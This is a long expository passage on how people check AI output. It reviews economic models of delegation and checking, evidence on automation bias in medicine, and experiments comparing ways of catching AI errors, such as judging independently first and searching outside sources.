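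If a worker's cost of doing the task by hand is 1 and α is just below 0.352, the worker's best choice is to do everything by hand. If α is just above 0.352, the best choice is to give everything to the AI and check its output with an effort of 0.75, which catches 35% of its errors. Two workers with almost the same checking ability can therefore work in completely different ways.

The jump occurs because, for any fixed checking effort, the worker's benefit rises or falls in a straight line as d increases. If delegating one task in ten is better than delegating none, delegating all ten is better still. The best d is therefore always 0 or 1, and a tiny difference in ability can switch it from one to the other. Checking effort changes gradually in this example. Among workers who delegate everything, one who is barely good enough for checking to be worthwhile will check only a little.

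In this first case, the jump harms the institution only slightly, lowering the success rate from 75% to 74% and the institution's benefit from 7.2 to 7.0. The damage is greater when the worker is bad at checking. A worker with an α of 0.1 never finds checking worthwhile. If this worker's cost of doing the task by hand is slightly below 1.4, they do it by hand. If it is slightly above, they hand everything to the AI and accept whatever it produces. The success rate then drops from 75% to 65%, and the institution's benefit from about 7.1 to 4.9. Huang and colleagues set the minimum acceptable benefit at 6.4, so this worker met the standard before AI arrived but no longer does.

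A better AI can also lower the success rate. If doing the task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, the worker who checks poorly ignores an AI that is right 65% of the time. When the AI improves to 68%, the worker does better to delegate, and the success rate falls from 75% to 68%. If the worker had as much at stake as the institution, they would still do the task by hand. But Huang and colleagues found that changing workers' incentives does not always help, and that stronger incentives can sometimes reduce the benefit to the institution. In slides for ICML, a machine learning conference, they recommend set procedures for checking and rewards for substantive checks.

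Workers in this model let through errors that the institution would want caught, even though they know exactly how reliable the AI is and how well they can check it. They do so without a lapse of judgement, unlike the people in the previous section, who accept errors because they defer to the AI or fail to think.

The jumps depend on three assumptions: more effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns; each extra bit of effort costs at least as much as the last; and, for a given effort, costs and benefits are proportional to the amount of work delegated. The third is the least realistic. People might first delegate the tasks that suit the AI best, in which case delegating some of the work could be better than delegating all or none. Huang and colleagues report that the main patterns persist in versions of the model with nonlinear delegation costs, tasks of varying difficulty and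 mistaken beliefs about the AI. Even so, if each type of task has its own switching point, a worker's overall use of AI could rise smoothly even though each switch is abrupt.

The basic model has no false alarms, since the worker never redoes a correct answer. It also covers one worker and one task at a time, so nobody learns from experience or loses skill through lack of practice. The model shows that sensible people could behave this way, but not how many do. Huang and colleagues apply it to real data as an illustration and leave it to future work to measure how many workers in actual professions get better or worse.

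### When to stop checking

A person checking AI output must decide when they have checked enough. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, discusses this difficulty in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden — and a drag on productivity* (2026), an article that the Kansas Press Association republished. Someone writing a report usually knows when it is finished, but someone checking it doesn't know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. Feigh calls the time and mental energy that checking takes the verification burden.

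The cost rule suggests when to stop. A check that finds nothing makes an error less likely, so the next check is worth less. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that an answer is wrong after a clean check is

p(1 − h) / (1 − p × h)

In the original example, with an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 60%, this is 0.02 / 0.97, or about 2.1%. A second check of the same quality would be worth 0.021 × 0.6 × $200, or about $2.50, but would still cost $4, so one check is enough. If an uncaught error costs $1,000, the person should stop after three checks, which are worth about $30, $12 and $5, because a fourth would be worth only $2.

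This calculation overstates the usefulness of repeated checks because it assumes that each has an independent 60% chance of finding the error. A reader who missed a wrong date the first time, perhaps because it looked plausible, will probably miss it again. After a check finds nothing, a different kind of check is usually more useful than another of the same kind.

Finding an error starts another round of correction and rechecking, as Feigh notes. In a Connext Global survey reported by HR Dive, nearly half the respondents said that correcting AI output takes about as long as doing the task by hand, and 11% said it takes longer. When correction takes that long and a person expects frequent errors, doing the task by hand may be better.

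Estimates of the time spent checking and redoing AI output are high but rough. Onrec's *AI mistrust is making work slower not faster* describes a UK survey for the company UnlikelyAI, whose respondents thought that employees in their organisation spent 2 hours 41 minutes a week using AI and 2 hours 30 minutes checking or redoing its output. They were guessing about colleagues as well as themselves, and the second figure doesn't separate checking from redoing. The time spent checking wasn't necessarily wasted, either. In Connext Global's survey (2026), 60% of respondents had been personally involved in a case where AI harmed an outcome, and 11% reported lost revenue or customers.

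People are also poor judges of the time AI saves them. Feigh cites a 2025 randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, and the trial timed the whole task, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from checking. Other research Feigh cites found real productivity gains from AI in office work.

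Rare errors make the stopping problem worse because, as the previous section noted, people may catch a smaller share of them. Feigh adds that finding nothing can feel like wasted work, so people may gradually become less vigilant. In the rule, this means the catch rate, h, falls along with the error rate, p. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2% and the catch rate falls from 60% to 40% as a result. The value of a check drops from $6 to $1.60. If the catch rate had stayed at 60%, the value would have dropped only to $2.40.

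People may also stop checking too early because they are sure they are right. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) gave students and academic staff four mathematical problems at three points over six months. On the hardest problem, 47.8% of answers were right, but the share of people who believed their answer was right was 34.6 percentage points higher, though fewer thought they could prove it. The pilot study had only 21 to 36 people at each point and no group without AI, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence. But someone that overconfident would put p far too low and see little reason to keep checking.

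### Whether checking becomes the scarce resource

If AI produces work faster but people check it no faster than before, checking may come to limit how much useful work gets done. Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue this in "Some Simple Economics of AGI", a paper about the transition to AI systems that can work independently across many tasks. As Murray summarises their argument in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, an AI can write thousands of lines of code in minutes, but reviewing them takes time and experience, and people don't gain more of either when the AI gets faster. Companies under competitive pressure will then release work that nobody has properly checked.

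The cost rule leads to the same prediction. If good checkers become scarce, their time becomes more expensive. In the original example, if the cost of a check rose from $4 to $7, checking would become unprofitable at an error rate of 5%. Uncaught errors would then rise from 2% to 5% of answers, even though the AI was no worse.

Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it, often in junior jobs, and AI is taking over some of that work. The researchers cite a fall of around 16% in employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI as an early sign. If the fall continues, there could be fewer experienced checkers later, but the figure does not show that they are scarce now.

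They expect companies to profit by taking responsibility for what their AI produces, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". This could reduce the conflict of interest that Huang and colleagues describe. A company that has to pay for uncaught errors bears the loss L, so it has an incentive to check whenever a check is worthwhile under the rule. It would still have to give its employees the same incentive.

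Machines can also check AI output. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut", because two AI systems that share the same assumptions can make the same errors and give people false confidence. This is a serious problem when one language model reviews another, but not for every automatic check. A program that adds up the lines of an invoice will detect a wrong total however convincing the invoice looks.

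An automatic check can be worthwhile even when it catches few errors, because it costs little. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, and a 5-cent automatic check catches half of these errors with no false alarms. That check is worth $5 per answer. About 2.6% of the answers that pass it are still wrong, so a $4 human check that catches 60% of the remaining errors is worth only about $3.10 per answer and is no longer worthwhile.

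But this depends on which errors remain and how much harm they do. If an uncaught error costs $1,000 instead of $200, the human check is worth about $15 even after the automatic one. If the automatic check removes only the obvious errors, the human catch rate might fall from 60% to 10%, and the human check would be worth only about $2.60. It would then make sense to pay people who can find the errors that the automatic check misses.

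## What a checker needs to know about the subject

The effort a check takes depends partly on how much the checker has to know. People often say that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which would allow someone to check work they could not have done. It is easier, though, to confirm that something exists than to confirm that nothing was missed. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. If an AI answers instead that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, the obvious check is to try all 24 primes up to 89.

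### Five suggestions to check

| Suggestion | What an outside test supplies | What the checker must know |
|---|---|---|
| A citation | Whether the source exists and contains the claim | Whether the source supports the conclusion |
| Code with tests | Whether the code gives the expected results on the tested inputs | What the right results are, and which inputs might cause trouble |
| A proof that a proof-checking program accepts | Whether the formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
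| A reading of a medical image | Nothing, until a biopsy or the patient's later health | How to read the image |
| A long report with omissions | The contents of the source documents, if there are any | What a complete report would contain |

Looking up a citation takes the least knowledge, since a reader with no legal training can discover that a court case does not exist. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes two further steps in checking a medical answer. The checker has to confirm that the AI interpreted its sources properly, for example that it did not apply a trial's results to patients whom the trial excluded, and that the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits the patient. An AI can cite every study accurately and still get the conclusion wrong. To detect this, a physician may have to read the studies and reach an independent conclusion, and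 Ashoo asks why a physician who has to do that would use an AI at all.

A person who can't program can still check code if they know what it should do. Suppose an AI writes a function that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Someone who knows this rule would test 2100 even if they can't program, while a good programmer who doesn't know it might not. Random tests are a poor substitute for knowing which inputs to test. If a fault affects one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing it.

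Ammann (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. Ammann wants to use AI to extend formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification. A proof can cover every possible input, whereas tests cover only some.

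Proof-checking programs provide the best support for the claim that checking is easier than producing. A person doesn't have to follow the proof, which may run to thousands of lines, but does have to read the statement it proves. The twin prime conjecture, for example, holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. An AI might formalise it like this: for every number N, there are two different primes p and q above N such that p − q is at most 2. It is easy to miss that nothing here requires p to be the larger prime. If p is 5 and q is 101, then p − q is −96, which is at most 2. The statement therefore follows from there being infinitely many primes, which Euclid proved, and the program would correctly accept a short proof of it. A person needs to understand the notation and the conjecture to notice the mistake, but doesn't need to be able to prove anything. In advanced mathematics,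 a statement may also depend on many earlier definitions, any of which could contain a similar mistake.

Someone checking an AI's reading of a medical image has no quick outside test, so they must rely almost entirely on their own knowledge. How much they need depends on the form of the suggestion. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that a doctor can easily inspect a region that an AI has marked, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. This might explain why AI assistance raised detection rates in large trials of breast screening and colonoscopy but did not help in a trial by Goh and colleagues, in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez offers this explanation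 only as a hypothesis, because the trial did not investigate why the physicians failed to benefit.

An AI's marks on an image don't help a reader find what the AI missed. Sánchez describes a small study in which ten breast-screening readers examined images with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

Omissions in a long report create the same difficulty. If an AI report on a flat for sale doesn't mention that the lease is about to run out, only a buyer who knows that leases matter will notice.

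Source documents make omissions easier to find, but a reader must still know which missing facts matter. *Large language models in healthcare* warns that leaving out a contraindication, a reason not to give a patient some treatment, may do as much harm as inventing a fact. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) evaluated how accurately language models summarise medical consultations. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences for the study, which found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. The two rates may not be directly comparable, since a missing fact is not a sentence in the summary.

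A person can check work they could not have produced if an outside test settles the difficult part and they know what result to expect. Without such a test, checking takes much the same knowledge as doing the work.

### How a novice can judge an expert

People who can't check an answer can still try to judge its source. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes these as the two ways to decide whom to believe when experts disagree: assess the issue, or assess the experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper, takes the second approach, because novices by definition lack the knowledge to assess the issue themselves. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice could use to choose between two experts:

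- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

**Arguments.** Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if novices can too. Much of an expert's argument is esoteric, so the novice has to judge how well the expert argues instead. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a weaker sign, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. A language model replies quickly and smoothly whether it is right or wrong, so this sign is nearly useless for checking its output.

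A model's explanations can make novices worse at judging its answers. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Orson Xu and colleagues in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool. Among laypeople, the tool's written explanations raised accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations lowered accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct ones did not significantly raise it.

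A second opinion adds evidence only if the second source is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when it is wrong. Goldman shows this using Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. For example, a claim might have a 50% chance of being true, and a source might endorse 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. The source's endorsement then raises the probability to 80%. An independent endorsement from an equally good source raises it to about 94%. But if the second source has a 90% chance of repeating the first source's endorsement, whether the claim is true or false, the probability stays at 80%.

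Asking the same model again may therefore add little. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement might be informative if, for example, the follower chose carefully whom to follow, but a second copy of the same model involves no such choice.

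**Credentials and interests.** A model has test scores instead of degrees. These can help a novice decide how far to trust it in general, but they don't show which of its answers are wrong. On interests, Goldman cites research on cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice can ask what a model's maker gains from its answers, but will find it hard to tell whether that interest affected any particular answer.

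Goldman thinks **track records** may be the novice's best evidence, because statements that only experts can assess may later become ones that novices can check. In 2000, few people could work out whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who is repeatedly right about such things must have knowledge that the novice lacks.

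Track records work for AI too, provided somebody collects the results. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, in a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not tell how often the model was wrong. Similarly, the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues learned how reliable their adviser was only when they received feedback.

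Test scores and track records are thus the most useful of Goldman's sources when the expert is a model, but they support only calibrated trust. In another of Goldman's examples, a novice who could not have repaired an air conditioner can see that it works again. This adds to the repairer's track record, but it also checks this particular repair, much as a test checks a piece of code.

### Experience and wrong suggestions

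If knowledge protects people from wrong suggestions, experts should catch more of them than novices. Much of the evidence comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category for how suspicious it looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

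| Radiologists | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column estimates accuracy on the 40 later mammograms by weighting the other two columns to reflect 28 right suggestions and 12 wrong ones. Copying every suggestion would have given 70% accuracy, so only the very experienced group did as well as the supposed AI. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right.

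Dratsch and colleagues compared right suggestions with wrong ones, not with unaided reading, so some of the drop could have occurred because the 12 mammograms were harder. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* includes an unaided comparison. Nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI, including some on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it was 63.3% both times. Each percentage is based on only 30 ratings, but the mammogram experiment showed the same pattern.

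Other studies had similar results. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, medical students and the least experienced physicians were the most likely to follow wrong advice about ear infections. In the skin study by Xu and colleagues, physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. However, the physicians also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

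### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

Doctors did much better in an experiment reported in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). The 38 intensive care physicians worked in a mock hospital room with a mannequin, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, each physician prescribed doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw doses that an AI had supposedly recommended. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. Physicians said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

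Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, which gives a d' (a measure of how well they told the two apart) of about 1.5. Festor and colleagues also report that physicians rejected 92% of the unsafe recommendations, but this figure includes cases in which a physician only asked for a senior opinion. It is not comparable with the 29%, which excludes such requests even though physicians made them after 36% of the safe recommendations.

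The physicians seem to have recognised the unsafe doses from what they already knew. Eye-tracking, which worked for half of them, showed that they looked longer at the AI's screen after an unsafe recommendation, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the patient's data. The errors were also easy to recognise, because Festor and colleagues defined "unsafe" as an extreme overdose or underdose. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the share of recommendations that physicians stopped.

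Senior physicians stopped slightly more of the unsafe recommendations than junior physicians did, but the difference was not significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time, compared with 28% for seniors. People who know the limits of their knowledge can partly make up for them if a more experienced colleague is available.

### A diagnostic assistant with errors of its own

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested a real assistant without planting any errors. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. The doctors could see the assistant's suggestions in 140 consultations, chosen at random, while in the other 120 it ran in the background. They could not consult any other source.

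Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. At least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after adjusting for differences between doctors and cases. The researchers' affiliations include Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, but the judges who marked the diagnoses didn't know which doctors had seen its suggestions.

Hiding some of the suggestions shows how often doctors make the same mistake as the AI independently. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) where the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40.4%) where it was hidden. The difference was not statistically significant. As in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people would probably have made many of the matching errors anyway.

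Visible suggestions also increased agreement when the assistant was right. If it made a leading suggestion in every consultation, the published counts imply that doctors agreed with 82% of the right suggestions they could see and 64% of those they could not. This increase of about 18 percentage points is close to the increase of about 17 for wrong suggestions, so the doctors' knowledge doesn't seem to have made them more selective about which suggestions to adopt. They probably benefited because the assistant was right more often than wrong.

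In the study by Cusacovich and colleagues, doctors who did worst without the assistant appeared to gain the most from it. Chance could explain part of this pattern, because the researchers measured ability by the same unaided results they used as the baseline. A doctor who was unlucky in the unaided cases would count as weak and then seem to improve with the assistant.

### How far knowledge protects

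These studies suggest that knowledge helps people resist wrong suggestions, but not always. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Knowledge seems to protect best against errors that look wrong to an expert, such as an extreme dose. It offers little protection against mistakes the expert would have made anyway, as the family doctors often did.

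Planted errors can't show how often experts will meet each kind of error. Researchers choose how conspicuous a planted error is, which partly determines how many people catch it. The radiologists and intensive care physicians were responding to invented suggestions, about a third of which were wrong, with no real patient at risk. Their results show that experts can be misled and can catch dangerous advice, but not how many of a working system's errors they would catch. The primary care trial used a real system's errors but had no novice group for comparison.

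Years of experience are an imperfect measure of knowledge, because experienced doctors may simply be more willing to overrule advice. To rule this out, researchers would need to test the doctors' knowledge directly and count how often they overrule correct advice.

Real errors have their own drawback, because somebody has to decide which suggestions are wrong. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* reports that expert evaluators in one study agreed only moderately on the type of hallucination and how risky it was. In the intensive care experiment, the physicians' own prescriptions for the same patient varied widely, and medicine has no agreed best dose for such patients. So when physicians stopped 29% of the "safe" recommendations, some of those decisions may have been reasonable disagreements rather than false alarms.

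## Which ways of checking catch more errors

Researchers have to assign a way of checking to people at random to find out whether it works. People who choose to check an AI's suggestions often catch more errors than people who don't, but they may also know more about the subject, care more about the result or already suspect a mistake, any of which could explain the difference.

Suppose half the people in a study know the subject and catch 60% of errors, while the other half don't know it and catch 20%. Suppose also that opening the source doesn't change how many errors anyone catches. If 80% of the knowledgeable people open the source and only 20% of the others do, those who open it will catch 52% of the errors and those who don't will catch 28%.

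Selection can also make checking look harmful. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people answered hard questions with help from a language model. On factual questions, participants who sent the model more than one message were less likely to answer correctly. The extra messages may not have caused the errors, since people who already knew the answer had less reason to keep asking.

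### People who choose to check

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded how 77 people from two universities worked with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give plausible false information and to defend it if challenged. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. They had 15 minutes for each task and a search engine next to the chatbot.

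The chatbot had 11 planted errors for the summary and 20 for the trip. Liu and colleagues measured overreliance on these tasks as the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's text, and on the ranking as how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. They cut the logs of clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, grouped similar stretches, and found five patterns associated with high or low overreliance.

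| Task | Low overreliance | High overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Pasted one to three times a minute, sometimes editing the text | Pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs |
| Summary and trip | Read the task closely before starting | No matching pattern |
| Ranking | Read the chatbot's answer, then ranked the items alone | Went back to the chatbot's answer for each item |
| Summary | Made small edits in particular places | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages |
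| Ranking | No matching pattern | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer |

Some people with high overreliance had doubted the chatbot. They raised sensible points, such as that there is no air on the moon, but they raised them with the chatbot itself. One participant who had argued with it reported that "it convinced me".

These patterns may be weak evidence of what would help. Anyone who pastes whole paragraphs from a faulty answer will paste its errors too, so the behaviour and the score partly measure the same thing. Someone who writes a very short summary will keep few errors even without checking it. The scores for the summary and the trip also don't count correct information that people removed, so they don't separate careful readers from merely suspicious ones. Liu and colleagues point out that time pressure, motivation and expertise could also explain the behaviour.

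### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A person who forms a view before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. Berger and colleagues studied a procedure based on this comparison. A person and an AI judge the same case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated the procedure rather than running it live. They combined answers that people had given without AI in ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In every dataset, the procedure was more accurate than people who had received the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and was 4.45 points overall. The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

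But the procedure caught fewer of the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the procedure was about 10 points more accurate than people with advice.

The table shows what happened when the first person disagreed with the AI. The last two columns give d' and c, counting each rejection of the AI's answer as a flag.

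| Who decided | Rejected wrong AI answers | Rejected right AI answers | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the AI's advice | 80% | 66% | 0.43 | −0.63 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 47% | 29% | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The gain came from the second person siding with the AI more often, as they were hardly better at telling right AI answers from wrong ones. In every 100 cases, the first person disagreed with the AI about 34 times, and the AI was right in about 21 of those and wrong in 13. On average, the first person settled about 18 of the 34 disagreements correctly and the second person about 21. Siding with the AI every time would also have settled 21 correctly.

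Berger and colleagues built a model to explain why people lose accuracy when they take advice. Let q be a person's accuracy and a the AI's. When the two disagree, let u be the share of right advice the person adopts and v the share of wrong advice. If people and the AI make their errors independently, then

accuracy with advice = qa + q(1 − a)(1 − v) + (1 − q)au

accuracy with a second person = qa + q(1 − a)q + (1 − q)aq

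The three terms in each formula cover the cases where both the person and the AI are right, only the person is right, and only the AI is right. Suppose people on their own are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. At the observed rates, people adopt 34% of the right advice (u) and 20% of the wrong advice (v), so with advice they get 75.4% right, while the procedure gets 82.6%. To match the procedure without adopting more of the wrong advice, they would have to adopt 64% of the right advice. That requires a d' of about 1.2, far above the observed 0.43.

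How well people need to tell good advice from bad depends on whether they are more accurate than the AI. In a dataset of genuine and fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the procedure just by taking more advice. In a dataset of book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so they would have needed to become much better at telling good advice from bad.

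Assuming that errors are independent overestimates how many the procedure catches. Under it, the second person in the example, who is right 70% of the time, would reject 70% of the AI's wrong answers, but the real figure was 47%. Cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, the procedure accepts it without another check.

In at least two of the datasets, the people who received advice had already given their own answer. Both sides of the comparison therefore judged first, so these results don't rule out a benefit to the individual from doing so. Judging first may reduce deference, as it seemed to for the physicians in the skin study by Xu and colleagues, but it can't draw attention to an error that the person also makes.

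### Reading arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on how people check answers to questions that most people can't answer from their own knowledge. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They answered once, questioned the language model GPT-3.5 in a chat, and answered again. They could not use outside sources. The model had correctly answered exactly three of each person's four questions when the researchers asked it directly.

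Participants got 55% of the questions right before the chat and 71% after. They would have got 75% right by copying the model's direct answers. They ended with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers, which gives a d' of about 0.6.

Even this catch rate is partly due to the model. In 20 of the 72 cases, its replies supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had earlier given the wrong one. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work if a model's errors were consistent.

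Before the chat, half the participants read the model's argument for each of the two answers. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. They did do significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong, with no sign of doing worse on the rest. If the two groups were equally accurate when the model was right, the four-point difference overall implies a gap of about 16 points when it was wrong.

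A better way of checking should produce this pattern, catching more errors without rejecting more right answers. But the comparison was exploratory, and the model had answered only one of each participant's questions incorrectly.

### Searching for outside evidence

In the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be right, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

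After up to 16 hours of research each, the freelancers answered about 74% correctly and were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer unread.

After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they didn't miss the errors entirely. But confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 participants who were offered a $15 bonus for each right answer.

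Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. They suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Bayes' theorem shows why this is a mistake:

odds of error after a check = odds of error before it × P(finding if the answer is wrong) / P(finding if the answer is right)

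Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and a person checks an answer by looking up a fact that nearly decides the question. If a source would confirm that fact for 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, a confirmation lowers the chance of an error from 25% to about 7%. If the person instead looks up background claims, which sources would confirm for 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, three independent confirmations lower the chance only to 22%. Someone who treats each of the three as equal to the confirmation in the first case will put the chance at 0.3%.

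People can easily spend time checking claims that don't affect the answer. Freelancers in one task had to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, so looking up both versions of that word in a dictionary would probably have settled it. Half the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them verify its answers. For this sentence, the list included checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options.

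The lists did not improve accuracy. People who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who did not. Among the first 67 participants, people with the lists did significantly worse than those without them. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answers. They also got 73% right, but their scores varied much more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two others got 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answer may have helped weak researchers and hurt strong ones. However, Recchia and colleagues recruited this group separately rather than assigning people to it at random, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion.

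The AI may also have been wrong mainly on questions where online sources are confusing. In that case, careful research could have made people more confident in a wrong answer even without any bias. Researchers could test this by randomly choosing who sees the AI's answer, then comparing people who saw it with people who didn't on the questions the AI got wrong.

### Answering critical questions about an AI's plan

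Before starting a long task, some AI tools show the user a plan. A mistake in the plan can affect everything that follows. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether answering questions about a plan helps people notice such mistakes. They had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans had a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. The drafts followed the plans, including the errors.

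One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both exercises, and a control group only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers recorded whether each person identified the planted error in it.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who considered what might go wrong accepted the most. The difference between these two groups was significant (p = 0.008), and none of the groups differed significantly in how often they wrongly rejected a sound plan. This suggests that looking for assumptions works better than imagining failures. But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the comparisons don't show that either method works better than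 clicking "Proceed".

A regression in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to contradict even this. It reverses the order in the main analysis, with accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions, 52% for the control group and 58% for people who imagined failures. The regression probably counted wrong feedback instead of right feedback. It also reverses the task results, showing higher accuracy on faulty plans than on sound ones, yet the accompanying text says the assumptions exercise reduced mistakes.

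If that is what happened, looking for assumptions cut the share of wrong feedback from 52% to 33%, a large benefit. But the appendix gives a p-value of 0.002 for this difference, which rises to 0.33 after a correction for multiple comparisons. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the exercise helps.

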